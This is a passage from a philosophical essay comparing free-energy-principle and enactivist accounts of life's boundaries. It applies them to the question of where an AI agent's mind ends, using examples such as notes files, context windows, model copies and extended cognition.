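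### Membranes and statistical boundaries

Di Paolo, Thompson and the cognitive scientist Randall Beer argued against a match in 2022, saying that defenders of the free energy principle had confused autopoiesis with the looser ideas of self-organization, integrity and persistence, which also apply to a crystal. Palacios and colleagues, for example, call a subsystem autopoietic because the flow of its internal and active states maintains the probabilities with which its states occur. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer replied that once those probabilities have stopped changing, nothing in the formalism has to be regenerated, and that the Markov blanket is there because the theorist assumed it.

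This also explains why the principle applies so widely. *Beyond representations* lists applications from signalling within cells to plant behaviour and social life, and attributes this generality to the mathematical construction, which under certain conditions allows a blanket in any system of the right statistical type. So the fact that the same formalism fits a cell and a brain is not good evidence that they share an organization.

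Their other objection about boundaries is that a bacterium also distinguishes itself from its surroundings by means far from its membrane. Many bacteria have an immune system, CRISPR, that recognizes viral DNA and cuts it up after it has entered the cell. The membrane and the immune system are both members of an operationally closed network, and neither is its edge. Water seeps into the cell, ionizing radiation damages DNA directly, and small rings of DNA called plasmids pass from one bacterium to another. The cell regulates some of these at the membrane and can deal with others only once they are inside.

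One can usually restore the blanket by adding variables. If the membrane's state includes every particle passing through it at each moment, then radiation and plasmids no longer bypass it. But the cell's "sensory" states would then include gamma rays that no part of the membrane responds to. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer call this problem a challenge rather than an incompatibility, because much depends on how each side defines "internal" and "external".

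They add that the world does more for an organism than inform it. One of their examples is a cosmonaut whose body grows less dense in space. They say weightlessness causes this change without informing the body that it should change. This example is weak, because bone contains cells that detect mechanical load and signal for more or less bone, which is fairly close to being informed. Their example of a glass of water is better. Water relieves thirst partly by changing signals to the brain, but the cells also need the water itself, which no signal could replace.

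Larger blankets formed during Palacios and colleagues' simulation, which may answer the complaint that theorists merely assume blankets. However, the simulation captures only part of what a cell does. Its elements sort themselves into an inside, a boundary and an outside, but they all exist from the start, and none decays or needs replacing. The simulation therefore shows how existing parts might arrange themselves into a boundary, which is self-organization, but it doesn't show a system producing its own parts, which is self-production.

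Kirchhoff and colleagues respond to a different worry, that the principle would count two coupled pendulums as agents. They distinguish mere active inference, which any system with a Markov blanket performs, from adaptive active inference, in which a system modulates how it senses and acts on its environment. They count only systems of the adaptive kind as autonomous, which correctly includes bacteria and excludes pendulums. But a heating system that checks the temperature more often in cold weather also modulates how it interacts with its environment, and it makes none of its own parts. The distinction captures something like adaptivity but leaves out self-production, which enactivists think gives a cell a stake in what happens to it.

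### Can a steady state have a history?

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer use the word "incompatibility" only for an objection about time. The standard derivation of the free energy principle assumes that a system settles into a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in any given condition stops changing, though matter and energy may still flow through it. Enactivists think that living things have histories that change what they can do and what matters to them. Such a history can change the laws that describe the system, and even which variables those laws include.

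They argue that adaptivity by itself rules out a steady state, since an adaptive act changes the conditions under which the system was operating. This seems too strong. When the bacterium *E. coli* runs out of glucose and finds lactose, it makes enzymes to digest the lactose. This switch changes a model's laws if the amount of those enzymes is a fixed setting in the model, but not if it is one of the variables. A bacterium whose food alternates regularly could adapt every few hours and still have a steady long-run pattern.

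Plasmids are a better example for the enactivists. Suppose a bacterium receives a plasmid with a gene for an enzyme that destroys an antibiotic. The enzyme was absent from the cell before, and now its production is part of the cell's network. The antibiotic used to be something to avoid and is now harmless, so the cell's norms have changed along with its chemistry. In principle, a theorist could include every gene the cell might acquire as a variable in advance, but nobody can list them all, and the cell may never return to its earlier state.

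Defenders have several ways to respond:

- Clark's idea that the whole life cycle is what persists suits a caterpillar, whose genes lay down the sequence of stages, but no such sequence includes the arrival of the plasmid. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer make the same point about people, who learn to drive or lose interest in a hobby without repeating a pattern. They also point out that Clark admits in a note that metamorphosis strains the assumption of a steady state.
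- One can say that the cell is in one steady state until the plasmid arrives and in another afterwards. This is probably a good description of most of the cell's life. It doesn't describe the change from one to the other, which is the part enactivists most want to explain.
- Friston and the philosopher Wanja Wiese have described the steady state as an idealization that holds relative to a period of observation. Scientists use idealizations all the time, so this is no reason to abandon models built on it. But Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer are right that a principle that holds only over suitable periods is not universal, and somebody has to say which periods are suitable.
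- The versions of the principle that describe whole paths don't require a steady state, and Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, which adopts this approach, should cope with a membrane whose molecules come and go. But its rules stay the same throughout a recording, so a plasmid that changed the rules would look like noise or like a new object. It also picks out a flame as readily as a cell.

The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the free energy principle already contains enactivism, but it doesn't rule out a future version that does. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer say explicitly that they are not offering an impossibility proof.

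### Metabolism

Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, makes a related criticism in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). She takes the principle's central claim to be that a living system survives by continuing to show the same "most likely" pattern of activity, and she argues that the purposive behaviour of living things goes beyond this. New Books Network's summary of the book describes the principle as an extension of the older tradition of cybernetics, which explained both guided missiles and animals as systems that use feedback to keep something stable. Nave thinks this kind of explanation is inadequate for organisms because of their metabolism.

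The principle can accommodate turnover of matter alone, because a theorist can define the boundary by amounts instead of particular molecules. A fountain keeps its shape while its water changes, and the invented cell stays at 100 units of membrane while replacing a tenth of it each hour. The harder problem is that a cell has to rebuild whatever does the regulating. If a missile's guidance fails, the missile flies off course, but an engineer could still repair the guidance system. When a cell stops metabolizing, its enzymes and membrane decay, and soon there is no regulator left to repair. We can therefore separate the controller from what it keeps stable in the missile, but not in the cell.

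In the Transmitter interview *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, Nave favours constraint closure, an idea from theoretical biology. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. Constraints are closed when each depends on processes that other constraints in the system channel. In the invented cell, the enzymes and the membrane each constrain the building of the other.

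Constraint closure improves on the older definition of autopoiesis because it specifies which things have to last for a while and which flow through. Defenders of the free energy principle can point out that it also relies on stability over short periods, since an enzyme counts as a constraint only because it stays roughly the same during the reaction. But closure concerns which constraints maintain which others, and no distribution of states contains that information, however steady it is.

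### Can enactivists do without inference?

Hohwy challenged enactivists to show that self-organization, as they understand it, doesn't bring an evidentiary boundary with it. They had an answer for self-production decades earlier. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer simulation of particles moving on a grid. Raw particles near a catalyst combine into links, which join into a chain. Raw particles can pass through the chain, but loose links can't. Links also decay at random. When a chain closes around the catalyst, spare links build up inside and fill the gaps left by decay, so the process inside the chain repairs it.

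Varela and Barry McMullin found in 1997 that the simulation's original program had relied on a rule missing from the published account. The rule kept spare links from joining one another before they could fill a gap. The system also doesn't make all of its parts, because the catalyst never decays. Still, the rules involve only particles, bonds and positions, and we can use them to explain how a boundary maintains itself without referring to evidence, a model or a prediction.

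Hohwy could reply that leaving a word out of a description doesn't remove what the word refers to. We can describe a pocket calculator entirely in terms of voltages, and it still adds. So enactivists need to show that talk of inference misses something, and the example of the bubble with the pump shows this. The bubble and the cell have the same statistics and therefore gather the same evidence for themselves, but only the cell produces itself. Self-production is therefore a different property from self-evidencing, even if every self-producing system is also self-evidencing.

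Sense-making is harder to describe without something like evidence. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use, including a close relative of the sugar galactose that acts on the same receptor. Swimming towards this chemical is a mistake for the bacterium, since it gains no food. The bacterium's only guide to the sugar is the receptor's signal, which doesn't distinguish the two chemicals. Hohwy's agent is in much the same position, since it can't tell an ordinary world from a demon's deception.

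Enactivists can say that this counts as a mistake because of the cell's metabolism, and that the cell needn't have inferred anything to make it. They seem to be right, as Clark's own example of a cell with fixed chemical reactions suggests. But they then concede that the cell deals with sugar through a signal that can mislead it. This gives Hohwy the gap he wanted between signal and cause, although he hasn't shown that the cell infers the cause from the signal.

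### Extended without being enactive

If self-evidencing doesn't amount to autopoiesis, or to operational closure under precarious conditions, then showing that a self-evidencing system reaches beyond the skin doesn't show that the system is enactive. Some of the systems discussed so far come apart on this point:

| System | Could have a Markov blanket? | Makes the parts that sustain it? | Acts to avoid breakdown? |
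|---|---|---|---|
| Salt crystal | Yes | No | No |
| Bubble with a pump | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes, at least roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Otto and his notebook | Yes, in some models | Otto's body does, but the notebook doesn't | Yes |

Clark's grounds for counting Otto's notebook as part of Otto's mind don't require the notebook to help regenerate Otto or to depend on him for its existence. If Otto died, the notebook would remain unchanged for years. The same is true if the boundary of his mind moves, so that it includes the notebook while he reads it and excludes it while he sleeps. A boundary that extended or moved in this way would support an extended mind, but an enactivist could still consistently say that the notebook was never part of Otto's cognition.

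Enactivism allows some things outside the body to belong to a living system. Certain insects dive with a bubble of air, which draws oxygen from the water as they breathe. The insect collects and renews the bubble, and would suffocate underwater without it. The bubble would also disappear without the insect, so it can reasonably be counted as part of a precarious, operationally closed network. We can argue this from how the insect and the bubble sustain each other, without finding a Markov blanket around them.

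An enactivist could try a similar argument for including Otto's notebook, based on his habit of using it. Enactivists apply operational closure to habits as well as to cells, because a habit lasts only if people keep exercising it. Each time Otto finds an address in the notebook, he becomes more likely to write down the next one, and if he stopped doing either, the habit would fade. The habit involves his brain, his hand and the page. Watching what happens when the notebook is missing for a week could help show whether the habit sustains itself closely enough to count as closed. Such closure would be evidence for an enactive mind that includes a notebook, unlike the correlations that put a blanket around Otto and his notebook.

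## Where would each reading place the boundary of an AI system's mind?

In many current software agents, a language model saves notes to a file and rereads them days later, much as Otto rereads the addresses in his notebook. The file can extend the agent's mind only if the agent has one. The readings discussed so far apply to self-evidencing systems, so we first need to know whether an AI system is one.

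Where an AI system's mind ends is a separate question from whether the system is conscious. Much of the inference that Hohwy places inside the human boundary is unconscious, and we could in principle draw the same kind of boundary in a machine that experiences nothing.

### Low surprise about text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. During training, engineers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to reduce

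L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, w)

where xₜ is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens and w stands for the weights. L is the average surprise of the text under the model, so training does for text roughly what learning does for sensory input on Hohwy's theory. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, describe training as the model's perception and point out that researchers have interpreted both kinds of learning as approximate Bayesian inference.

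A model's expectations keep changing after training, even if its weights don't. Suppose a museum appoints a director called Okafor. When an article first mentions her, the model might give her name a probability of 0.0001, which is a surprise of 9.2 nats. A few paragraphs later, it might give the name a probability of 0.5 where a name is due, and the surprise is only 0.7. (These numbers are invented.)

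Predicting text well does not keep a language model in existence. The model might give the last word of "the company has deleted the old model" a probability of 0.9, and the surprise would be just as low if the sentence were about the model itself. Its weights are a file on a disk, which lasts equally long whether the model's predictions are good or bad. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, by contrast, Hohwy says that an agent disappears if its Markov blanket breaks down. The surprising input a fish gets out of water is a sign that it may soon die, whereas surprising input to a language model is only an unusual piece of text.

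The dark room problem also applies to language models. A model that has written the same word fifty times will often give that word a probability close to 1 of coming next, so it could keep its surprise near zero by repeating the word forever. An animal that stayed in a dark room would starve, but repetition doesn't harm the model unless somebody decides to replace it.

Companies keep and copy the models that predict well, so good prediction helps a model to persist, but this doesn't show that the model is self-evidencing. Publishers also reprint accurate dictionaries, and a dictionary doesn't gather evidence for its own existence. Hohwy (2026), in *Self-evidencing agents*, says that self-evidencing agents connect action and perception in a "fundamentally self-supervised way". Engineers also call the training of language models self-supervised, but they mean that the text supplies the right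 answers without human labels. People still choose the text, run the training and decide when to stop.

A fixed model answering one prompt is self-evidencing at most in Hempel's original sense. If it treats a passage as part of a legal contract, that hypothesis explains the wording and the wording supports the hypothesis, but the model's existence doesn't depend on either.

### When outputs return as inputs

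In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), including Clark and Friston, contrast generative AI with living organisms. They say that an organism's model has to control the interactions that keep the organism alive, so it must capture how the organism's actions will change its sensory input. Acting also lets the organism test its model. They describe generative AI's learned models as passive and argue that genuine understanding requires testing a model through action.

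This contrast combines two differences. An organism's actions change its later input, and its life depends on how well it acts. Kulveit and colleagues respond mainly to the claim that language models can't act. They treat a model's outputs as the active states of a Markov blanket, because people follow its plans, publish its text and feed its answers into other software. Some of the results end up in the text that trains later models. In 2023 they thought models mainly lacked a fast route back from action to perception, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year.

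"Predictive Minds: LLMs as Atypical Active Inference Agents" expected developers to speed up the feedback loop between a model's actions and its perception of their effects. Later models could train on published text that earlier models wrote, developers could fine-tune the next version on conversations with users, or a model could keep learning while in use. The paper predicted that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves and lead them to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intended this.

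Suppose a model suggests the name "moonfern" for a newly discovered plant and botanists adopt it. The next model may give the word a probability of 0.2 where the old one gave 0.01, so the surprise of seeing it falls from 4.6 nats to 1.6. The old model's output has made the world less surprising, but for a different set of weights. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that successive models would have to be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another. On that view, the self-evidencing system would be a lineage of models, much as Clark takes the system to be an insect's whole life cycle, not just the caterpillar. However, a company has to build each new model, whereas a caterpillar develops into a butterfly by itself.

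Agents already have a much faster loop that needs no training. A coding agent can run a test, read the result, change the program and run the test again. This looks like active inference, except that the agent can work toward the outcome that is more surprising under its model. If the model correctly gives a failed test a probability of 0.8, failure has a surprise of 0.22 nats and success a surprise of 1.61 nats, yet the agent keeps changing the program until the test passes.

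A defender of active inference can represent the goal as a separate distribution that gives success a probability of 0.99. Relative to that distribution, failure has a surprise of 4.6 nats, and fixing the program reduces it. This is legitimate, but we could represent almost any goal this way, so it isn't evidence that the agent works by reducing prediction error. Also, once the agent's actions have helped make the test pass, it usually stops running.

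### Robots that have to keep running

A robot whose continued operation depends on its own predictions and actions is self-evidencing in a stronger sense than the coding agent. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) starts from the observation that many natural systems use energy to maintain their structure, and applies the free energy principle to machines. If a delivery robot has 30% of its battery left and loses 10 percentage points an hour, but its model predicts a loss of only 5, it will plan for six more hours of work and stop after three. But somebody could recharge and restart the robot a year later, which isn't possible with an animal that has starved.

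In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) ask how to build an artificial agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. They accept that it is hard to build a robot that produces itself as a cell does. Following Di Paolo, they suggest giving robots self-sustaining habits instead. Such a habit, like smoking, needn't help the agent survive. A robot with habits of this kind could treat some situations as good or bad for its way of life. They call this sensorimotor autonomy.

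They think the free energy principle can describe this with nested Markov blankets. One process enables another when its active states keep the other's sensory states within their expected range, and in an autonomous system the processes enable one another. Their proof of concept is a simulation by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues of a bacterium that can either run forward or tumble to change direction. The bacterium chose between the two actions by comparing their expected free energy, and it found its way towards food at least some of the time.

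The simulation shows that one calculation can balance seeking information against pursuing a goal, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy. The simulated bacterium swims towards sugar because its model includes a preference for sugar, and nothing suggests the preference would fade if the bacterium stopped swimming. Kiverstein and colleagues themselves say the simulation doesn't show biological autonomy, and they leave formal models of their proposal to future work.

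| System | Does its output change its later input? | Can poor prediction stop it running? | Does it rebuild its own parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model answering one prompt | Only by adding to the text it continues | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Only if a person or program ends the run | No |
| Robot that recharges itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A museum's software agent

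Most current agents are closer to the coding agent than to the robot, so it is doubtful that they self-evidence in the sense that concerns their own existence. We can still ask where each reading would place the boundary if they did.

Suppose a museum uses an agent to answer its mail and keep the opening hours on its website correct. The agent has fixed weights and a context window, which is the text the model can use at one time. It also has a notes file that it rereads, a search tool and a user, the museum's curator. Other copies with the same weights work for other museums. A program called a harness assembles the context, carries out searches and saves notes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) presents this division of labour as a general trend, in which developers move memory and skills out of the weights and into structures they can inspect and reuse.

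Researchers disagree about which of these things to study. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ability missing from a bare model may appear once the model has a harness, and that studies of "cognition" in these systems are about different units. Nobody developed the four readings below for an agent with these parts, so the verdicts are inferences from each reading's premises. Defenders of the readings might not accept every verdict.

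| Part | Hohwy's functionalist internalism | Nested or moving boundary | Ecological-enactive reading | Self-production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Inside, if running them counts as inference | Inside while they run | Part of the agent's skills | Outside, because other people maintain them |
| Context window | Unclear | At the edge for one step, inside for a whole task | The situation to which the skills respond | Doesn't help to maintain the agent |
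| Notes file | Outside if the agent looks it up, otherwise unclear | Inside while it guides the work | Possibly part of a habit | Doesn't help to maintain the agent |
| Search tool | Outside | Usually outside | Something the agent can use | Outside |
| User | Outside, as a hidden cause | Outside, or inside a larger system | Part of the surroundings | A living system with her own boundary |
| Other copies | Separate unless they share evidence | Separate, or one group if they share notes | Separate if their situations differ | No living system to share |

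Hohwy is a functionalist, so he can accept a mind that runs on silicon. On his view, the search tool and the curator are outside the agent's mind because the agent has to use the text it receives to infer what the website contains and what the curator wants. The weights seem to be inside, since they determine every prediction. But Hohwy thinks the brain compares each prediction with what comes next and passes the error between levels, and the model doesn't have to do this when the agent runs. If he thinks a mind requires that process, he may have to say that the agent has no mind.

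On the nested reading, the boundary depends on what we want to explain. We might include only the model and its context to explain why the agent misread a sentence, but add the search tool and the curator to explain how the website stays correct. On Clark's view that the boundary moves, the notes file could be inside while it guides a reply and outside while the agent checks it for mistakes. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) mentions criticism that Markov blankets don't suit open systems with porous or short-lived boundaries, and an agent that lasts for one email seems to be such a system.

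Bruineberg and colleagues' ecological-enactive reading starts from an agent's needs and skills. The museum's agent has skills, and a page with the wrong opening hours may prompt it to act, but the need for correct hours belongs to the museum. So one could conclude that the relevant agent is the curator, acting with the help of software. To find a boundary that belongs to the software, we would need something like the habits Kiverstein and colleagues describe.

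The self-production reading gives the clearest answer, that the agent has no boundary of the relevant kind. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that Markov blankets are meaningful only after we have identified a living organization by other means, including its closure and how it maintains its own material. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that processes such as autopoiesis generate an organism's boundary, which the blanket describes statistically. The museum's agent doesn't produce its weights, servers or electricity, so on this reading drawing a blanket around them would not give it a mind, however well the blanket fitted the data.

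### Is the context window input or memory?

Let cₜ be the context at step t, aₜ the token the model produces and oₜ any text that arrives from outside. Then

aₜ is drawn from p(a | cₜ, w)

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ followed by aₜ and oₜ

The weights and the present context determine the probability of each possible next token, so learning what the curator is thinking or what the website says wouldn't help anyone predict which token will be drawn. With the weights fixed, the context is therefore a Markov blanket around the calculation of the next token. The model may save intermediate results to work faster, but it could recompute them from the context, so they carry no additional information about the outside.

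The Markov blanket is exact, but it encloses very little. Inside it is a calculation that starts again for every token, while the agent's record of the task, including its plan, is part of the blanket itself. An exact blanket therefore doesn't seem to be enough to mark the boundary of a mind.

We can also put the context inside the agent and draw the boundary at the text that enters and leaves. The agent then has an inner record of its task. But its present input no longer separates it from the world, because the context may still contain a message that the curator sent an hour ago. The complete history of text in both directions does separate the agent from the world.

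Hohwy's test is whether something does the inferring or is evidence the system has to explain. The curator's message looks like evidence, and a plan the model has written for itself looks like part of the inferring. But both are text in the same window, and the model processes them in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a model's output becomes part of its own "sensory" state, and compare this to a person who can't distinguish her own actions from outside influences. In 2023 they suggested that it might help to mark which text the model had written. Chat systems now use such markers, but the model processes the markers as text too.

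A functionalist should care about what a line in the window does, not who wrote it. If an intruder secretly changed one line of the agent's plan, the new line would guide the agent exactly as the old one did. So a functionalist shouldn't put the agent's own writing inside the boundary and everyone else's outside. Once the curator's message has entered the window, it too can do the job that remembering the message does for a person. It therefore seems best to put the context inside when explaining how the agent carries out a whole task, though the context is input when explaining a single token. Hohwy's theory doesn't determine which of these two systems is the agent unless we use his long-run criterion, and neither system lasts very long.

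### Is the notes file memory or a trusted source?

Suppose the notes file contains a note that the museum closes on Mondays. An agent that has to decide to open the file is in roughly Otto's position. It predicts that opening the file will produce useful text, so Hohwy can call the file a trusted hidden cause. But many harnesses insert notes into the context automatically at the start of a session. The model doesn't have to represent the file as an object or choose to consult it, and the note simply makes some answers more probable. That is close to how Hohwy describes Inga's memory. The same note can therefore fit either description, depending on how the harness is set to load it.

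*Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes an engineering version of the parity principle based on speed. A store can count as an agent's working memory if reading it is fast compared with a step of reasoning and the agent's loop regularly consults it. Reading a store in the same process takes about 100 microseconds, while reading one across a network takes about 110 milliseconds. If a step of reasoning took 50 milliseconds (an invented figure), using the nearby store would lengthen it by 0.2%, and using the distant one would more than triple it. *Memory in the Loop* therefore treats the distant store as an external tool.

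Speed affects whether an agent can use a store at every step, but it seems a poor test of what belongs to a mind. A woman may need ten seconds to remember a former neighbour's name, but that memory is still part of her mind. *Memory in the Loop* says that its engineering results would be the same without the philosophy, so those results can't show that the fast store is part of a mind.

*The Library Theorem* (2026) goes further and says that a language model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, not the old one with a tool. It bases this on the exponential advantage that an index provides. Finding one note among a million in alphabetical order could take a million steps if you read them one by one, but takes only about 20 if you repeatedly halve the range. So the model with an index can do things that the model alone can't do in the same time. A researcher with a library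 catalogue gets a similar advantage, though, and we don't usually conclude that the catalogue is part of her mind.

*The Library Theorem* adds the more useful condition that the external store must be authoritative. Suppose the weights favour the answer that the museum opens daily, because most of the training text gives the old hours. If the agent reads the note about Mondays and still gives that answer, the note isn't working as its memory. Researchers can test this by changing notes and checking whether the answers change to match. Passing the test would show that the agent relies on the file, but it would rely on an authoritative timetable in the same way.

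*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports experiments with agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Across several algorithms and environments, things in an agent's environment could substitute for some of its internal memory, although the agents weren't trying to store anything there. The paper concludes that a memory process can extend across the usual line between agent and environment. Engineers often draw that line for convenience, which is a good reason not to use it as the boundary of a mind. But we still need a reason to think that everything in the memory process belongs to the agent.

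A habit might give an enactivist a reason to count an agent's notes file as part of its mind. A harness might delete any note the agent hasn't used for 30 days. The note "check the hours before replying" would lead the agent to check them, and acting on the note would keep it from being deleted. If the agent stopped for a month, the note would disappear and the pattern would end. This pattern is a little like a precarious, self-sustaining habit, and the notes file is part of it.

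The weights are harder to place. They make this habit possible, but the habit does nothing to sustain them. By the rule for operational closure, the weights are therefore a background condition, as sunlight is for a plant. It would be strange to count the file as part of the agent but not the weights. An enactivist could answer that the network consists of processes, such as reading and replying, and that stored numbers aren't processes. But the servers would also keep running without this habit, so the example lacks much of the mutual dependence found in a cell.

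### Are copies of an agent one system or many?

During training, many machines may work on different text and combine what they learn into one set of weights. Evidence that reaches one machine then changes the predictions of all of them, so we can reasonably call them one learner. After training, a message to the museum's copy changes nothing in a copy working elsewhere. Hohwy's account ties an agent to a body of evidence, so it seems to imply that there is one system during training and many once the copies are in use.

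The copies do resemble one another. Suppose we don't know which of two versions of the weights a company has installed, and think each equally likely. Version A greets French visitors in French with a probability of 0.9, and version B with a probability of 0.1. Before we see anything, the probability that the second copy will use French is 0.5. If the first copy uses French, the probability of version A rises to 0.9, and the probability that the second copy will use French rises to

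0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Once we know the version, we can learn nothing more about the second copy from the first copy's greeting. Like identical twins, the copies are alike because they have a common origin, not because they communicate. But if they share a notes file, one copy can write that the museum will close on 3 May and another can act on it. On the nested reading, they can then be treated as a larger system for some purposes.

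People usually meet an AI system through a conversation, which suggests another way of counting. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that what we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity bound to a conversation's memory thread, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware instance. He calls this entity a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which remains one cart and keeps its contents even though different machines around the world may support it at different times.

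The case against counting by hardware is strong. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a single conversation may run on a changing set of processors in data centres on several continents. It concludes that identifying an AI agent is closer to psychological accounts of personal identity, which look for continuity of features such as memory, than to bodily accounts. If we instead counted by weights, the museum's agent would be the same agent as one that shares its weights but knows nothing about the museum.

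A conversation is not always a stable unit either. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied agents given a persona, a character with its own identity. The persona was very stable while the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, specified it. When the researchers removed the prompt, some agents returned to the model's default identity, although a rich conversation could sustain the persona for a time. The change could occur with no obvious sign in the agent's behaviour. So a stored description of a character doesn't ensure that the system keeps speaking as that character.

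Chalmers could say that one quasi-agent changed its quasi-beliefs about who it was, or that another took over the thread. Either seems possible, and the theory of self-evidencing doesn't help us choose. Similarly, if the museum's agent begins a new conversation every morning but inserts yesterday's notes from a shared file, we could count a new entity each day or one that has lasted for months.

Chalmers and Hohwy also differ in that Chalmers asks what a user is addressing, while Hohwy asks which system gathers evidence for itself. A thread can be a good answer to Chalmers's question even if it does nothing to keep itself going. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these interactions and avoids the more interesting matter of experience. But we can count conversations without knowing whether anything in them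 is conscious, and Chalmers's "quasi-" terms make that easier.

### When the agent is part of its user's mind

An AI system could be part of a person's mind without having a mind of its own. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argued in his 2025 article *Extending Minds with Generative AI* that AI systems can in principle be components of a person's extended cognition. He also proposed "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that keep such extension from damaging the person's own thinking.

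The museum's agent is a better candidate than a search engine because it keeps information the curator gave it. *MemoSync* (2026) claims that as software developers come to rely on what an agent remembers from their work together, its memory gradually becomes part of their extended cognition. It also recommends letting developers see which memories influence their work and decide what the agent should keep, revise or use. This would give them something like the control they have over a notebook, though unlike a notebook, the agent can also choose what to save and bring up.

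Reliance alone is again too weak a test. One of the stricter conditions for Otto is that he accepts what he reads without checking it. This seems to conflict with cognitive hygiene, which requires people to be critical of what an AI system tells them. Clark could reply that the curator can check the agent's record occasionally and trust it between checks. People treat their own memories in much the same way, as when someone who often forgets birthdays looks them up.

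*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a different route to extension. Some defenders of the extended mind don't require a tool to do the same job as a part of the brain, because it can also complement the brain by making possible a process that neither could carry out alone. This suits AI systems, which often do things human memory doesn't, such as drafting ten replies in a few seconds. But two human co-authors can also write a book that neither could have produced alone, and we still count two minds. *Hallucinating with AI* applies the idea to delusions, and argues that a person and a chatbot can develop them together. A delusion developed this way wouldn't by itself show that the chatbot is part of the person.

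Hohwy would treat the software as one more trusted cause of the curator's input. His objection that an extended mind contains overlapping agents is stronger here than it was for Otto, because the software might be an agent and a notebook plausibly isn't. If the curator's mind includes the software, and the software has a mind for which she is a hidden cause, then the two minds overlap in a very odd way. Clark can accept this by giving each system its own boundary. Someone who requires self-production avoids the problem, because only the curator is alive.

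Even if the agent extends the curator's mind, it isn't obvious how much of the agent does. The same weights serve thousands of other people, so including them would make all these minds overlap. Her notes and conversations are more specific to her, and she would lose them if the company closed her account. But they do nothing without a model to read them. If the company installed new weights, the same notes might lead to different answers, and on the extended view the company would have changed part of her mind.
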